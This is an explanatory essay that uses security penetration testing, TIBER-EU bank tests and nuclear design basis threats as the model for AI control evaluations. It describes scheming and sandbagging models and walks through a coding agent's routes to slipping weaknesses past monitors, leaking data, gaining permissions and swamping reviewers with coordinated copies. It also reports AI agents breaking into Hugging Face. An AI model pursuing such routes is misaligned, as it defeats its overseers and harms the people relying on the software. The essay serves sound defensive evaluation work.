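# Security red teaming and penetration testing as the template for AI control evaluations

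## What penetration tests, red teams and control evaluations are

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm even if the model were deliberately trying to defeat them. These evaluations matter because developers now let models write and run code, read internal documents and act through company accounts, and a model with that access could do real damage if it pursued goals its developers never intended.

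For more than fifty years, organisations have asked security specialists to attack their computers under agreed rules and report how they got in. Control evaluations are based on this practice and keep its main parts: one team attacks, another defends, the attackers start inside the defences, and a threat model sets the limits of the test. The threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what must be protected. Security testers imitate a person the defender wants to keep out or catch, whereas testers in a control evaluation imitate software that the defender built and wants to keep using.

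### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

Security staff run several kinds of test that outsiders often treat as the same. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the system's owner wants to learn.

A vulnerability scan uses a program to compare the software versions and settings on an organisation's machines with a catalogue of known flaws and list the matches. The list takes little effort to produce, but it is easy to read too much into it. A listed flaw may be useless to an attacker because it sits behind another barrier, and the scan will miss any flaw that nobody has catalogued.

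A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find exploitable flaws. The owner needs one to learn whether an attacker could get in. The tester tries to exploit a suspected weakness and sees how far into the system it leads. This can reveal, for example, that two flaws that look minor on a scanner's list together give access to the payroll database.

A red-team exercise tests the defenders as well as the machines. The red team is the people or programs that play the adversary, and the blue team is the people and systems that defend. According to IBM, which sells these exercises, a penetration test determines whether an attacker can breach a system, while a red-team exercise determines whether the organisation's staff, processes and technology can detect the attacker and respond. IBM advises against telling the blue team about the exercise, because defenders who know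 an attack is coming will not behave as they normally do. Only a few insiders, the white team, know of the exercise and manage it. (IBM and the European framework of 2025 call this group the control team, a name unrelated to AI control.) The white team and the red team agree beforehand on flags, which are concrete targets whose capture counts as success. If the red team cannot advance in the time it has, the white team may give it some access or information, known as a leg-up, so that the exercise still tests the later defences.

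Suppose the red team takes three weeks to reach the payroll database, and no one in the security operations centre, where staff watch for signs of attack, notices. The main finding is that the team went undetected for three weeks. Repairing the flaw that let the team in would not fix that problem.

Actual usage is looser than these definitions. IBM describes a rule in the latest revision of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, that calls for red-team exercises on top of penetration tests. The wording is so loose that one provider could send staff fake phishing emails, another could run a long scenario based on intelligence about real attackers and ending in simulated data theft, and both could claim to comply. A reader therefore learns fairly little from a test's label, and more from knowing which adversary the testers imitated and what they were trying to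 find out.

### War games and time-sharing computers

The colours come from military games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game called Kriegsspiel in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also traces the American usage to Cold War simulations. Officers who write a plan tend to assume the enemy will do what the plan expects, and playing against a live opponent is an easy way to find out where they were wrong.

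Computer specialists were doing red teaming before they called it that. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, with pioneering red teams in the 1980s, but break-in tests on behalf of the government go back to the 1960s. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, tie these tests to the arrival of time-sharing. Earlier computers ran one user's program after another. A time-sharing computer let several people work at once from separate terminals, so their programs and data were in the machine's main memory at the same time. By 1963, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could serve 24 users this way. The risk that one user could read another's files worried the armed forces much more than it worried universities, because the armed forces wanted to keep secret files on machines that people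 without the right clearance also used.

RAND staff carried out penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the government. In 1967 Willis Ware of RAND opened a conference session on the security of such systems, and Bernard Peters of the NSA told the audience that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". Peters was thinking of the user, who might have written a program to steal something. Half a century later, control evaluations treated the program itself, an AI model, as potentially hostile.

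The Defense Department set up a task force under Ware the same year, with members from the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, universities and contractors. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), was marked Confidential even though, according to a note at the front, everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. The report dealt mostly with how to design systems that label users, terminals and files by level of secrecy and enforce those labels. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote the task force's view that operating systems, the master programs that run a computer, were too large and complex to test exhaustively.

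Major Roger Schell of the US Air Force thought the task force had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned another study, led by James P. Anderson, a consultant who had served on Ware's technical panel. By then several "tiger teams" had worked on time-sharing computers, looking for ways around the security controls. The name came from aerospace, where in the 1960s it meant a group of specialists assigned to find every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, noted that every known tiger team had succeeded.

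Anderson saw weaknesses in the method. He wrote that a team's results depended heavily on who was in it, and that repairing the flaws it found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team ever failed to break in, the owner would learn only that the system's security was unknown. He cited a recent case in which the user and the manufacturer of a large system responded to a successful break-in by making more than 250 changes to its operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

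### Anderson's malicious user

Anderson's report matters here mainly because of the adversary he chose, a person who already has an account on the system, whom he called the malicious user. He argued that existing defences formed a barrier around the computer and its users, which worked reasonably well against outsiders but did nothing about this person. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explains that the term avoids a futile argument about motives, because a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee with the same access pose the same technical problem. It also remarks that people who suggested an agent might already be in place were often told they were being paranoid.

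Security testers now call a test that begins in this position an assumed breach. Control evaluators begin there too, and they treat motive as Anderson did. They assume the model has bad intentions, without trying to establish whether it does, and look at what it could get away with.

Anderson also described an inside attack from start to finish, on a Honeywell time-sharing computer whose operators knew about the danger. They had already denied ordinary users the most powerful programming language and removed several features from another, FORTRAN, to stop anyone from running unapproved instructions.

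1. The attackers looked for a way out of the restricted FORTRAN. They tried some ideas on a similar machine at another site, found that the obvious routes were closed, and then came across one type of instruction that the system did not check properly.
2. They used that gap to run instructions of their own, which the operators believed they had made impossible.
3. With this new freedom they turned to the operating system and found a second flaw. When the system looked up a user's entry in its master catalogue, it did the work in memory belonging to that user's program, and it did not wipe the memory afterwards.
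4. They asked for entries that did not exist. The system searched the catalogue, reported an error, and left other users' names and passwords behind for them to read.
5. They could now log in as anyone on the system.

In general, the attacker finds a flaw, builds an attack around it, uses the control he gains to look for the next flaw, and stops when he reaches the information he wanted. Here, the attack needed both flaws. A tester who reported only the FORTRAN gap might well have been told it was a curiosity.

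Anderson asked why the system had not reacted in the fourth step, when a user kept requesting entries that did not exist. The reason was that honest users did the same thing whenever they created a new file, so the operators could not treat the requests as suspicious without getting in the way of ordinary work. The attack also left no trace. Distinguishing an attack from ordinary work is even harder when monitoring an AI model, because nearly everything a scheming model would need to do resembles something the developer has asked it to do.

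Anderson estimated that finding and exploiting a flaw would cost under $3,000 in a typical system and about $8,000 in one with all its known flaws repaired. He concluded that the Air Force should stop patching systems and instead design them to be secure from the start. A 1974 study of Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had taken security seriously, further supported his conclusion.

### AI control and its evaluation

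AI control refers to safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its developers. Much other safety research tries to give models good goals, but people who work on control allow for the possibility that this has failed without anyone noticing. The model might be scheming, which means it pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides that it does so. A control evaluation tests the safeguards by having a red team act as a model trying to defeat them. Control evaluations came out of work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, from late 2023.

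For example, a company uses a model as a programming assistant that is allowed to change the company's code. The company's worst fear is that the assistant will slip in a hidden weakness that someone could exploit later. The blue team, which in a control evaluation means the people and systems that design and run the safeguards, sets up a monitoring program that reads every change and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The red team then plays the assistant, deciding what it would write, and when, if it were trying to get such a weakness into the code unnoticed. Afterwards the evaluators measure how often the red team succeeded, how often the safeguards stopped it in time, and how much legitimate work the safeguards delayed or blocked.

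The evaluators are testing whether the harm is achievable at all, as in a penetration test, and whether the defenders would notice and act before it was done, as in a red-team exercise. A developer may then use the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument holds only if the red team did at least as well against the safeguards as the real model could, which is called the stand-in assumption. This assumption can fail if the red team lacks skill or, when a model plays the red team, if that model sandbags (deliberately underperforms).

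Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should count as a branch of ordinary security red teaming. But they consider misaligned AI, which acts on its own in ways its developers did not intend, a substantial departure from existing threat models, because the software itself becomes the adversary. The closest parallel they find is the insider threat, which is roughly the problem Anderson started with.

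### Red teaming for misuse, and tests of inclination

The AI red teaming that most people have heard of is a different kind of exercise. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON held a public contest in which, according to CSET, thousands of people signed up to get eight language models to misbehave, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a math problem or revealing a fake credit card number. In the usual form of such an exercise, testers receive a list of things the model should not do, then try one prompt after another until it does them (CSET 2025).

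This is red teaming for misuse, in which the adversary is a human user and the model's refusals are part of the defence. A control evaluation doesn't count those refusals as a defence, because it treats the model as the possible adversary. A system can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request from users may be monitored so lightly that it could act as it liked. Another model may give in to persistent users but have so few permissions, and be supervised so closely, that it could do little harm on its own.

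The tests also differ in what they cover. Misuse testers often test the model alone, which both Majumdar and colleagues and CSET criticise because harm usually depends on what surrounds the model. A control evaluation on the model alone would make no sense, because the safeguards under test are the permissions, monitors and people around it. AI red teaming has also drifted from its origins in security testing. Sinha and colleagues report that, in a review covering 99 papers on AI red teaming, none described a pre-engagement stage, when security testers settle goals and rules with the client.

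Tests of a model's inclinations are easier to confuse with control evaluations, because they too concern a model that might misbehave of its own accord. An evaluator puts the model in a situation where it has the chance to deceive someone or break a rule and watches what it does. The aim is to find out whether the model *would* misbehave. A control evaluator wants to know whether it *could* succeed. A rough formula shows how the two fit together:

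P(harm from scheming) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

Tests of inclination help estimate how likely a model is to attempt harm, while control evaluations help estimate only how likely it is to succeed if it tries.

A scheming model by definition hides its goals, so it has every reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. An honest model and a sufficiently careful dishonest one would both be expected to pass a test of inclination, which is a good reason to also test whether an attack would succeed. The limitation of control evaluations is that they don't measure how likely an attack is. A developer could discover that its safeguards would fail badly against a hostile model, spend heavily on better ones, and never learn whether the model was hostile. That limitation seems acceptable while inclination is so hard to measure, but it means that neither test can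 replace the other.

### How the security terms carry over

The table sets the parts of a security test beside their counterparts in a control evaluation.

| Security test | Control evaluation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder or disloyal insider | The model, on the assumption that it is scheming | **Worst fit:** the model is also the product in use |
| Stolen access | Permissions that the developer granted | Well, once the test starts from inside |
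| Testers who imitate the intruder | People or programs that choose the model's actions | Only as well as the stand-in assumption holds |
| Flags | Unacceptable outcomes, such as a hidden weakness in released code | Well, if testers can tell when one has occurred |
| Security operations centre | Monitoring staff and the software that alerts them | Fairly well, though a model may act faster than staff can read |
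| Case files on known attackers | Nothing comparable for scheming models | **Worst fit:** testers have no record to imitate |

The comparison in the intruder row breaks down after detection. A company can remove an intruder from its network without losing anything useful, but if it shuts out its model, it loses the work the model was doing. It also loses some of that work whenever a safeguard slows the model down. The blue team could win any control evaluation by blocking everything, so a safety score means little without a usefulness score. The Air Force that Anderson studied had a mild form of this problem, since its malicious user also had legitimate work to do. Anderson estimated that the precautions then in force, such as separate computers for separate levels of secrecy, cost the Air Force about $100 million a year. The Honeywell operators had removed useful features from FORTRAN, and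 the attackers still got through.

Mature security exercises start from intelligence about who real attackers are, what they target and which methods they favour. IBM recommends using this intelligence to choose scenarios, and the British and European schemes for testing banks rely on it. Nobody has comparable intelligence about scheming models. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk so far, or had shown misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That judgement will date quickly, but even a growing list of incidents in which AI agents overstep their permissions would not provide the missing intelligence. Investigators would still have to show that a model was concealing a goal of its own, and the models that concealed their goals best would not appear on the list.

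Anderson could document part of his problem by citing William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, two NSA employees with full clearance who defected to the Soviet Union in 1960. But he admitted there was no evidence that anyone had ever planted a "trap door", a secret way in, in the commercial software of the day. He planned for trap doors anyway, because planting one presented no technical difficulty and the Air Force installed its suppliers' updates without question. Control evaluators also have to reason from what a model could do with the access it has, so much depends on the document in which they write down that reasoning.

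## Writing the threat model and setting the scope

The evaluators write the threat model before the red team starts work. If they leave a system out, nobody will attack it, and if they describe a weak adversary, weak safeguards will pass. Financial and nuclear regulators have both had to make rules for writing threat models. European financial authorities start from intelligence about real attackers, while the US nuclear regulator describes a hypothetical attacker that every power plant must be able to defeat.

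### Scoping a test of a bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework for tests in which a red team attacks the live systems of a bank or another financial firm. Some firms volunteer for these tests, and EU law requires others to undergo them. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the firm works out what it has to protect before anyone chooses an attacker:

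1. The firm lists its critical functions, meaning those whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers a maximum of ten adequate.
2. It identifies the systems that support each function, usually including those that outside suppliers run, and gives each system at least one preliminary flag.
3. It hires an outside intelligence provider, which studies who might attack the firm and what an attacker could find out about it, such as leaked passwords or details that employees have posted online.
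4. The provider drafts a long list of scenarios. The head of the white team picks at least three of them, after hearing from the provider, the red team and the authority that oversees the test.
5. The parties revisit the flags in the light of the intelligence, and the red team writes a plan for capturing them.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) uses payments between banks as an example. One system that supports this function is the firm's connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The red team could capture one flag by showing that it can disrupt the firm's internal SWIFT equipment and delay payments, and another by diverting money to a different account. For every flag, the firm states whether the attack would compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability (whether it would expose data, alter something or stop a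 service). It also states what the red team has to do to prove success, because the two sides could otherwise disagree about whether the red team had captured the flag.

The firm must list every critical function, including those it leaves out of the test, and explain each omission. Its management body should approve the document, and the authority then validates it. DNB, the Dutch central bank, calls the flags "crown jewels" in its template for Dutch firms, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), and asks for wording that senior managers can follow. These requirements are sensible, because managers need to understand the document to object to what is missing from it.

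The scope limits the red team's targets but puts few limits on how the team reaches them. The ECB allows the red team to use any part of the firm's IT to get in or to move closer to a target, even if no critical function depends on that part. Where a supplier runs some of the IT, the ECB recommends contracts that permit testing on it.

### What a scenario has to state

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the red team to describe the actor, motive, target and expected path of each attack.

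The actor may be a particular group or a general class, such as organised criminals. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the intelligence provider should rank possible attackers by intent and capability, and explain why it has excluded the others. It must also support each motive with evidence. In the ECB's invented example, a group working for a hostile state has put a neighbouring country's payment processor out of action for two weeks, and now has orders to look for a way into European payment firms. These details explain why the group would target payment firms in particular, and why it would want to halt payments rather than steal money.

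The target consists of the function, the systems behind it and the flags. The path runs from the first break-in, through the firm's systems, to the flag and out again. The red team describes this path using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and lists alternatives in case the first approach fails, along with any leg-ups it may need. Together, the scenarios must include at least one threat each to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a firm can't test only for data theft and leave out outages.

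An AI developer could copy the first two steps of this procedure almost unchanged, because a company can decide what it must protect without knowing who might attack it. The third and fourth steps are harder to copy because they rely on case files, which don't exist for scheming models.

### Scenario X

TIBER-EU makes some allowance for attacks that nobody has seen. At most one of the selected scenarios may be a "Scenario X", which does not have to come from intelligence about a real attacker. The testers can build it around techniques they expect to appear, or combine known techniques in a new way.

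The ECB's reason is that the defenders may know the usual techniques well enough to spot them at once, in which case a capable attacker would try something else. The testers should still base Scenario X on developments they expect and tailor it to the firm. They can leave some details open until the red team is at work. If nobody has planned a Scenario X, the parties may agree during the test to turn one of the other scenarios into one.

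Scenario X is the closest precedent in security testing for an adversary with no track record, but a limited one. In a bank's test, at least two other scenarios are based on evidence, and the ECB tells intelligence providers to concentrate on what is realistic rather than what is theoretically possible. In a control evaluation, every scenario would be a Scenario X. Control evaluators also have to imagine the attacker itself, whereas a bank's testers mostly have to imagine new techniques.

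With so little evidence to limit the choice of attacks, the red team may choose the ones it finds most interesting, and the developer may prefer the ones it expects to survive. Evaluators can reduce both problems by requiring whoever proposes a scenario to name the permission, measured ability or past incident that makes it plausible. A scenario with no such support is probably a poor use of the red team's time.

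### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have also had to plan for attackers they know little about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives commercial power plants a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against "with high assurance". According to the NRC, the design basis threat has been part of the regulations since 1979.

The description covers the number of attackers, their training, their weapons and equipment, and any inside help. In the 1990s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it specified one team of three people and a single "passive" insider, who could supply information about the plant but would not join the assault. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and allowed for a larger vehicle bomb. It keeps the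 exact figures secret. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that put these changes into the regulations, includes several coordinated groups of attackers, attacks from the water and cyber attacks. It does not cover attacks from the air, as World Nuclear News noted in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

The NRC's analysts had very little intelligence about threats to nuclear plants in particular. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), they based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells around the world, and the vehicle bomb on bombs that terrorists had already used. For the weight each attacker could carry, they relied on the judgement of staff and contractors with security backgrounds. They didn't know who might attack a plant, so they worked out what terrorists in general could do, and control evaluators can do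 much the same for AI models.

The main advantage of a design basis threat is that it sets a clear pass mark. The NRC stages mock attacks to find out whether a nuclear plant can defeat the attackers in the description. Operators know what they have to build, and the regulator can hold every plant to the same standard. A TIBER-EU test has no pass mark, because the ECB wants firms to learn from the test rather than pass or fail it. An AI developer could set a standard like the NRC's by stating the permissions, skills and number of copies of the model that its safeguards must hold against. An outsider could then judge whether that adversary was strong enough.

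### Who decides how strong the attacker is

A fixed attacker gives operators a reason to argue for a weaker one, because they have to pay for the defences. When the NRC circulated a draft in 2003, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several items. It wrote that defending against one proposed weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. The analysts then removed a number of the weapons the institute had objected to and reduced the vehicle bomb to the size it had proposed. They kept one disputed weapon, which according to the NRC's own analysis had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s, but the commissioners who head the agency voted to remove it too.

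GAO concluded that the process made it look as though the NRC had fitted the threat to what the industry thought feasible, though it did not claim to have proved that the industry had dictated the changes. It also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably face. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2006), a watchdog group, complained more bluntly in a letter to the NRC's chairman that the agency set its standard by what it believed private guards could handle, instead of by the actual threat.

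NRC officials told GAO that they made the changes after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. They also said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. In the 2007 rule, the NRC denied that cost defined the threat, and agreed that the law did not allow it to consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate. It argued instead that the law limits the weapons private guards may use, and that it would be unreasonable to make them responsible for an attacker they could stop only with weapons reserved for soldiers and police.

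This answers the charge about money fairly well, but it largely concedes POGO's point. The NRC describes the threat as the largest adversary that private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against. A plant that passes has therefore shown that its guards meet that expectation, which may not be enough. The arrangement is defensible because the police and the armed forces share responsibility for stronger adversaries. A company that tests its safeguards against its own model may have no such backup. If it chooses a weaker adversary because it can't afford to defend against a stronger one, it should say so in the threat model and describe the stronger one.

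It also helps to separate the people who assess the threat from the people who pay for the defences. In 2003 the same NRC analysts studied the intelligence while collecting the industry's comments, which the agency said it had done to save time. It told GAO it would in future finish the first analysis before consulting anyone with a stake in the result. For an AI developer, this would mean that the team waiting to release a product does not help write the first description of the adversary.

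The argument over insiders is the part of this history closest to AI control. The industry said it could find no cost-effective defence against an employee who took part violently in an attack, and estimated the cost of extra staff alone at $5 million per site per year. The NRC kept this insider in the threat model, but said plants could make such an insider less likely through a "human reliability program", which includes tests for drug and alcohol abuse. An AI developer could similarly screen its model with tests of inclination, but a scheming model could pass them, so good results should not lead the developer to assume a less hostile adversary in its threat model.

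### Permissions, capabilities and incidents

Control evaluators have to build their adversary from the model's permissions, its measured capabilities, and recorded incidents.

People writing a threat model can take the model's motive from the red team's flags, without evidence that the model has it. If one flag is a leak of customer data, they assume that the model wants to leak customer data. They must also decide whether the model would mind getting caught afterwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 rule describes attackers who are willing to die. Commission officials explained to the Government Accountability Office that a thief has to get past the guards on the way in and on the way out, while a suicidal saboteur only has to get in. Similarly, a model that wants to leak a secret might not care what happens to it once the secret is out. A model that wants to plant a weakness in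 a product has to keep it hidden until customers have installed the product, so the company has more time to catch it.

The model's permissions are the best place to start, because the company can look them up. They show what the model could do without defeating any safeguard. But a list of permissions leaves out what the model can do indirectly. Staff act on its advice, and other programs run the code it writes, often with greater permissions than the model has. The list may also be wrong, for instance if an administrator forgot to withdraw temporary access. Evaluators should therefore check what the model's accounts can actually do, and trace who or what uses its output.

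A threat model based on permissions alone would include far too many scenarios, since a model that can write code can in principle write almost anything. Measured capabilities, such as scores on tests of hacking skill, help evaluators decide which routes deserve the red team's time. If a model has shown that it can do something, that is a strong reason to include it in the threat model. But these measurements miss skills that nobody tested or that the model concealed by sandbagging, and they go out of date when the company switches to a newer model. A failed test is therefore only a weak reason to leave something out. The NRC made a comparable change to its list of weapons in 2007, when it replaced "up to and including" with "including" to give itself more flexibility.

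Recorded incidents are useful because they can reveal routes that nobody had thought of, and managers find it harder to dismiss something that has already happened. But the records describe older models, which often had fewer permissions, and they omit whatever nobody noticed, so they are a poor guide to which attacks can be ruled out. In 2003 the NRC's analysts recommended excluding attackers who enter a plant by air, because terrorists had made little use of that tactic against fixed sites. An argument like this needs a long record. The analysts had decades of terrorism to draw on, whereas companies have been giving AI agents broad access for only a few years.

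Sinha and colleagues recommend that, before a test begins, red teams estimate the value of an AI system's assets and the likelihood that someone will exploit them. For a scheming model, a company can estimate the value, but any figure for the likelihood would be little more than a guess. It makes more sense to rank the scenarios by how much damage they would do and how directly the model's permissions would allow it to cause that damage.

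### A coding agent inside a company

Suppose a company sells billing software to hospitals and uses an AI agent to write some of its code. The agent can read all the company's code, propose changes to it and run tests on the company's build machines, which turn code into finished software. It can also read a test database and download free software libraries from the internet. It can't approve its own changes or release anything to customers. A monitoring program checks each proposed change, and an employee has to approve it.

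The evaluators follow the sequence the ECB sets out. They first identify what the company must not lose, then look for permissions that lead to it, and finally set the flags.

| Asset | Unacceptable outcome | Route, in terms of permissions | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released software | A hidden weakness reaches the hospitals | The agent proposes changes, which staff approve and release | A harmless marker, agreed beforehand, gets into a release and nobody raises the alarm |
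| Patients' bills | Copies leave the company | The agent can read the test database, which contains some real bills, and can connect to the internet | A dummy bill arrives on a server that the white team runs |
| The agent's permissions | The agent gains access that nobody approved | The agent can propose changes to the files that set access rights | The agent's account has a right that is not on the approved list |
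| The release service | Staff can't send out an urgent repair | The agent can start jobs on the build machines, which the release service also needs | A practice repair misses its deadline |

The red team can capture any of these flags without hurting a hospital, and both sides can tell when it has. The table also covers integrity, confidentiality and availability, as the ECB requires. If the evaluators had listed only the first row, which is what most people worry about with a coding agent, they would have missed the real bills in the test database.

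They can then write a scenario in the ECB's form for each row. In the first row, the actor is the model the company uses now, with its present permissions and no outside help. Its motive is to get a weakness into the hospitals' software and keep it hidden until the hospitals have installed it. The target is the released software, with the marker standing in for the weakness. The expected path is that the agent takes an ordinary task, includes the marker in its proposed change, gets it past the monitoring program and the human reviewer, and waits for the next release.

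The evaluators also write down what they are leaving out and why. They exclude outsiders who try to manipulate the agent, because that calls for a separate test of misuse. They exclude theft of the model, because the supplier keeps it on its own machines and the company uses it over the internet, and attempts to deceive staff by email, because the agent has no email account. But reviewers read any comments the agent attaches to its proposed changes, so misleading comments stay in scope.

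Each of these reasons depends on facts that may change. If the company later gives the agent an email account, the reason for excluding email will no longer hold, and the evaluators will have to revise the threat model before anyone relies on the old result.

### Two scoping errors

Suppose the engineering department commissions a red team exercise and excludes the build machines because the operations department owns them. Those machines run the agent's code whenever it runs a software test, and they may have access to systems that the agent can't reach directly. The red team stays within scope and captures no flags, and the company concludes that its safeguards held, even though the exercise didn't cover one of the most likely ways around them.

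The ECB's rules make this mistake harder to make. A bank has to justify leaving out a critical function, and which department owns it has no bearing on risk. The red team may also go through any of the bank's systems to reach its target, whoever runs them. The operations department could still have a good reason to refuse a test, since one that went wrong might delay a real repair. In that case the evaluators can test on a copy of the machines. If they can't build one, they should report alongside the result that the machines weren't tested.

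The other error is to assume there is only one agent. The threat model refers throughout to "the agent", so the red team plays one, but the company runs forty copies at the same time. Suppose the monitoring program sends two changes a day from each copy to a reviewer, who has time to read twenty. During the test she gets two and reads them carefully. In normal operation she gets eighty and leaves sixty unread, so the safeguard fails even though no copy has exceeded its permissions.

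If several copies share a hidden goal, they can also do things that one copy can't. One might write a change while another advises the reviewer on it, and they may be able to pass messages through shared files. Agents have already coordinated in ways their developers did not intend, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threat model should therefore state how many copies run at once, what they share and whether any check the others' work.

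The NRC faced a similar question about how to count attackers. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for nineteen, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that even official accounts differed: one government report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation counted a single act by four coordinated teams. The cautious answer is easier to find for copies of an AI model, because they all come from the same training. If one copy is scheming, the others probably are too, so the company should plan for forty adversaries that want the same thing.

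## Starting from an assumed breach

At the billing company, the red team would start with everything the coding agent already has, including its account and its permission to propose changes. In an assumed breach, security testers also start inside the outer defences, even though they imitate an adversary the organisation tries to keep out.

### Why testers begin inside

Red teams have much less time than the attackers they imitate. According to *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide by mnemonic, a firm that carries out tests under the ECB's framework, an advanced attacker has six months to two years, while a red team has four to six weeks for each scenario. The attacker may also have government funding and doesn't have to avoid causing damage. If a red team spends its weeks failing to get in, the organisation learns only that its outer defences can hold for a few weeks against people who follow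 rules, and not what an intruder could do once inside. An intruder will probably get in eventually, since it takes only one employee in a thousand to open the wrong attachment.

A team that starts inside can spend all its time on the inner defences, such as the limits on each account and the staff who watch for signs of attack. But the test doesn't show how hard it is to get in, so an organisation that wants to know that needs a separate test or an earlier stage of the same one.

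Anderson's malicious user was already an adversary of this kind in 1972, but for decades many organisations put most of their effort into keeping outsiders out. By the 2010s, officials and large companies were saying openly that this would not be enough. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA's work on protecting government systems, told a conference in Washington that systems had to be built to assume that adversaries would get in. A 2014 Microsoft paper on the security of its cloud services called this approach "assume breach". Microsoft kept its preventive measures, but it also had a red team attack its live systems and measured how long the blue team took to detect the attack and recover.

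### Two tests at the same time

On 25 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simultaneous red-team exercises it had run on two volunteer organisations, which it did not name. Organisation A is in the government services sector and Organisation B is a water utility. According to WaterISAC's summary for the water industry, *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the red team used nearly identical methods against both, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with the defenders than with the attack.

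At Organisation A, the red team took over four workstations, then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Security software raised alerts, but nobody acted on them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) quotes CISA's finding that thousands of false alarms, some ranked as more serious, had obscured the real ones. Staff examined some of the alerts the red team had caused, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the machine or what it was for, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). The organisation had several security operations centres, which used different tools and couldn't see one another's alerts. The red team read the defenders' email to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack. Nobody had, and the organisation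 learned of the attack only from CISA.

At Organisation B, three employees clicked on malicious links, and each click led to a medium-severity alert. According to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the defenders isolated the three machines after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which ended the red team's access.

CISA then switched to an assumed breach. The utility's IT staff opened one internal machine to the red team, giving it the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the original attack. The team then fully took over the utility's domain, the central system that controls who can log in to which machine, which meant it could pose as any employee. It also reached sensitive business systems and could read every employee's email from the public internet.

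Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that, after the restart, an automated alert blocked a suspicious cloud login. Staff detected the red team on a machine guarding the route to the water plant's control network and isolated that machine too.

According to the headline of Starks's article, the water sector passed, and Organisation B certainly did well at noticing a break-in. But if CISA had stopped after the first 20 minutes, the utility would have received an excellent report and kept weaknesses that could let an attacker take over the whole domain. The restart revealed those weaknesses, but it did not show that the original attack would have succeeded, since the defenders had already stopped it. Unlike Organisation A, which lost its domain to an attack from outside, Organisation B lost its domain to an attack that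 started from a machine its own staff had opened.

Both organisations also had trouble controlling access after the first break-in. Neither had a good procedure for cancelling the tokens that keep a user logged in to cloud services, so an intruder who lost control of a machine could still have access to the cloud. Neither organisation used a Microsoft feature that restricts accounts belonging to programs rather than people, and CISA said its red team had never seen any organisation use it. AI agents may work through such accounts, and eWEEK notes that these restrictions matter more as companies adopt agents.

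### Two earlier tests

CISA found similar problems to Organisation A's when it tested a large federal civilian agency without notice in 2023 (CISA, 2024). In the first five months of the roughly eight-month exercise, the red team took control of the agency's domain and used it to get into a partner organisation's network. When CISA then told the security operations centre about the exercise, the staff did not appear to be investigating any of this activity. Some system administrators had noticed odd activity and spent weeks looking into it, but the centre didn't know about their work. CISA had also promptly told its contacts at the agency about the flaw that first let the red team in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch.

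The length of this test affected its findings. The red team first broke into one part of the network, but it could not cross from there into the part that ran Windows and had to find a separate way in. CISA thought a real attacker could probably have crossed eventually. A red team with only six weeks might have reported that the barrier between the two parts worked.

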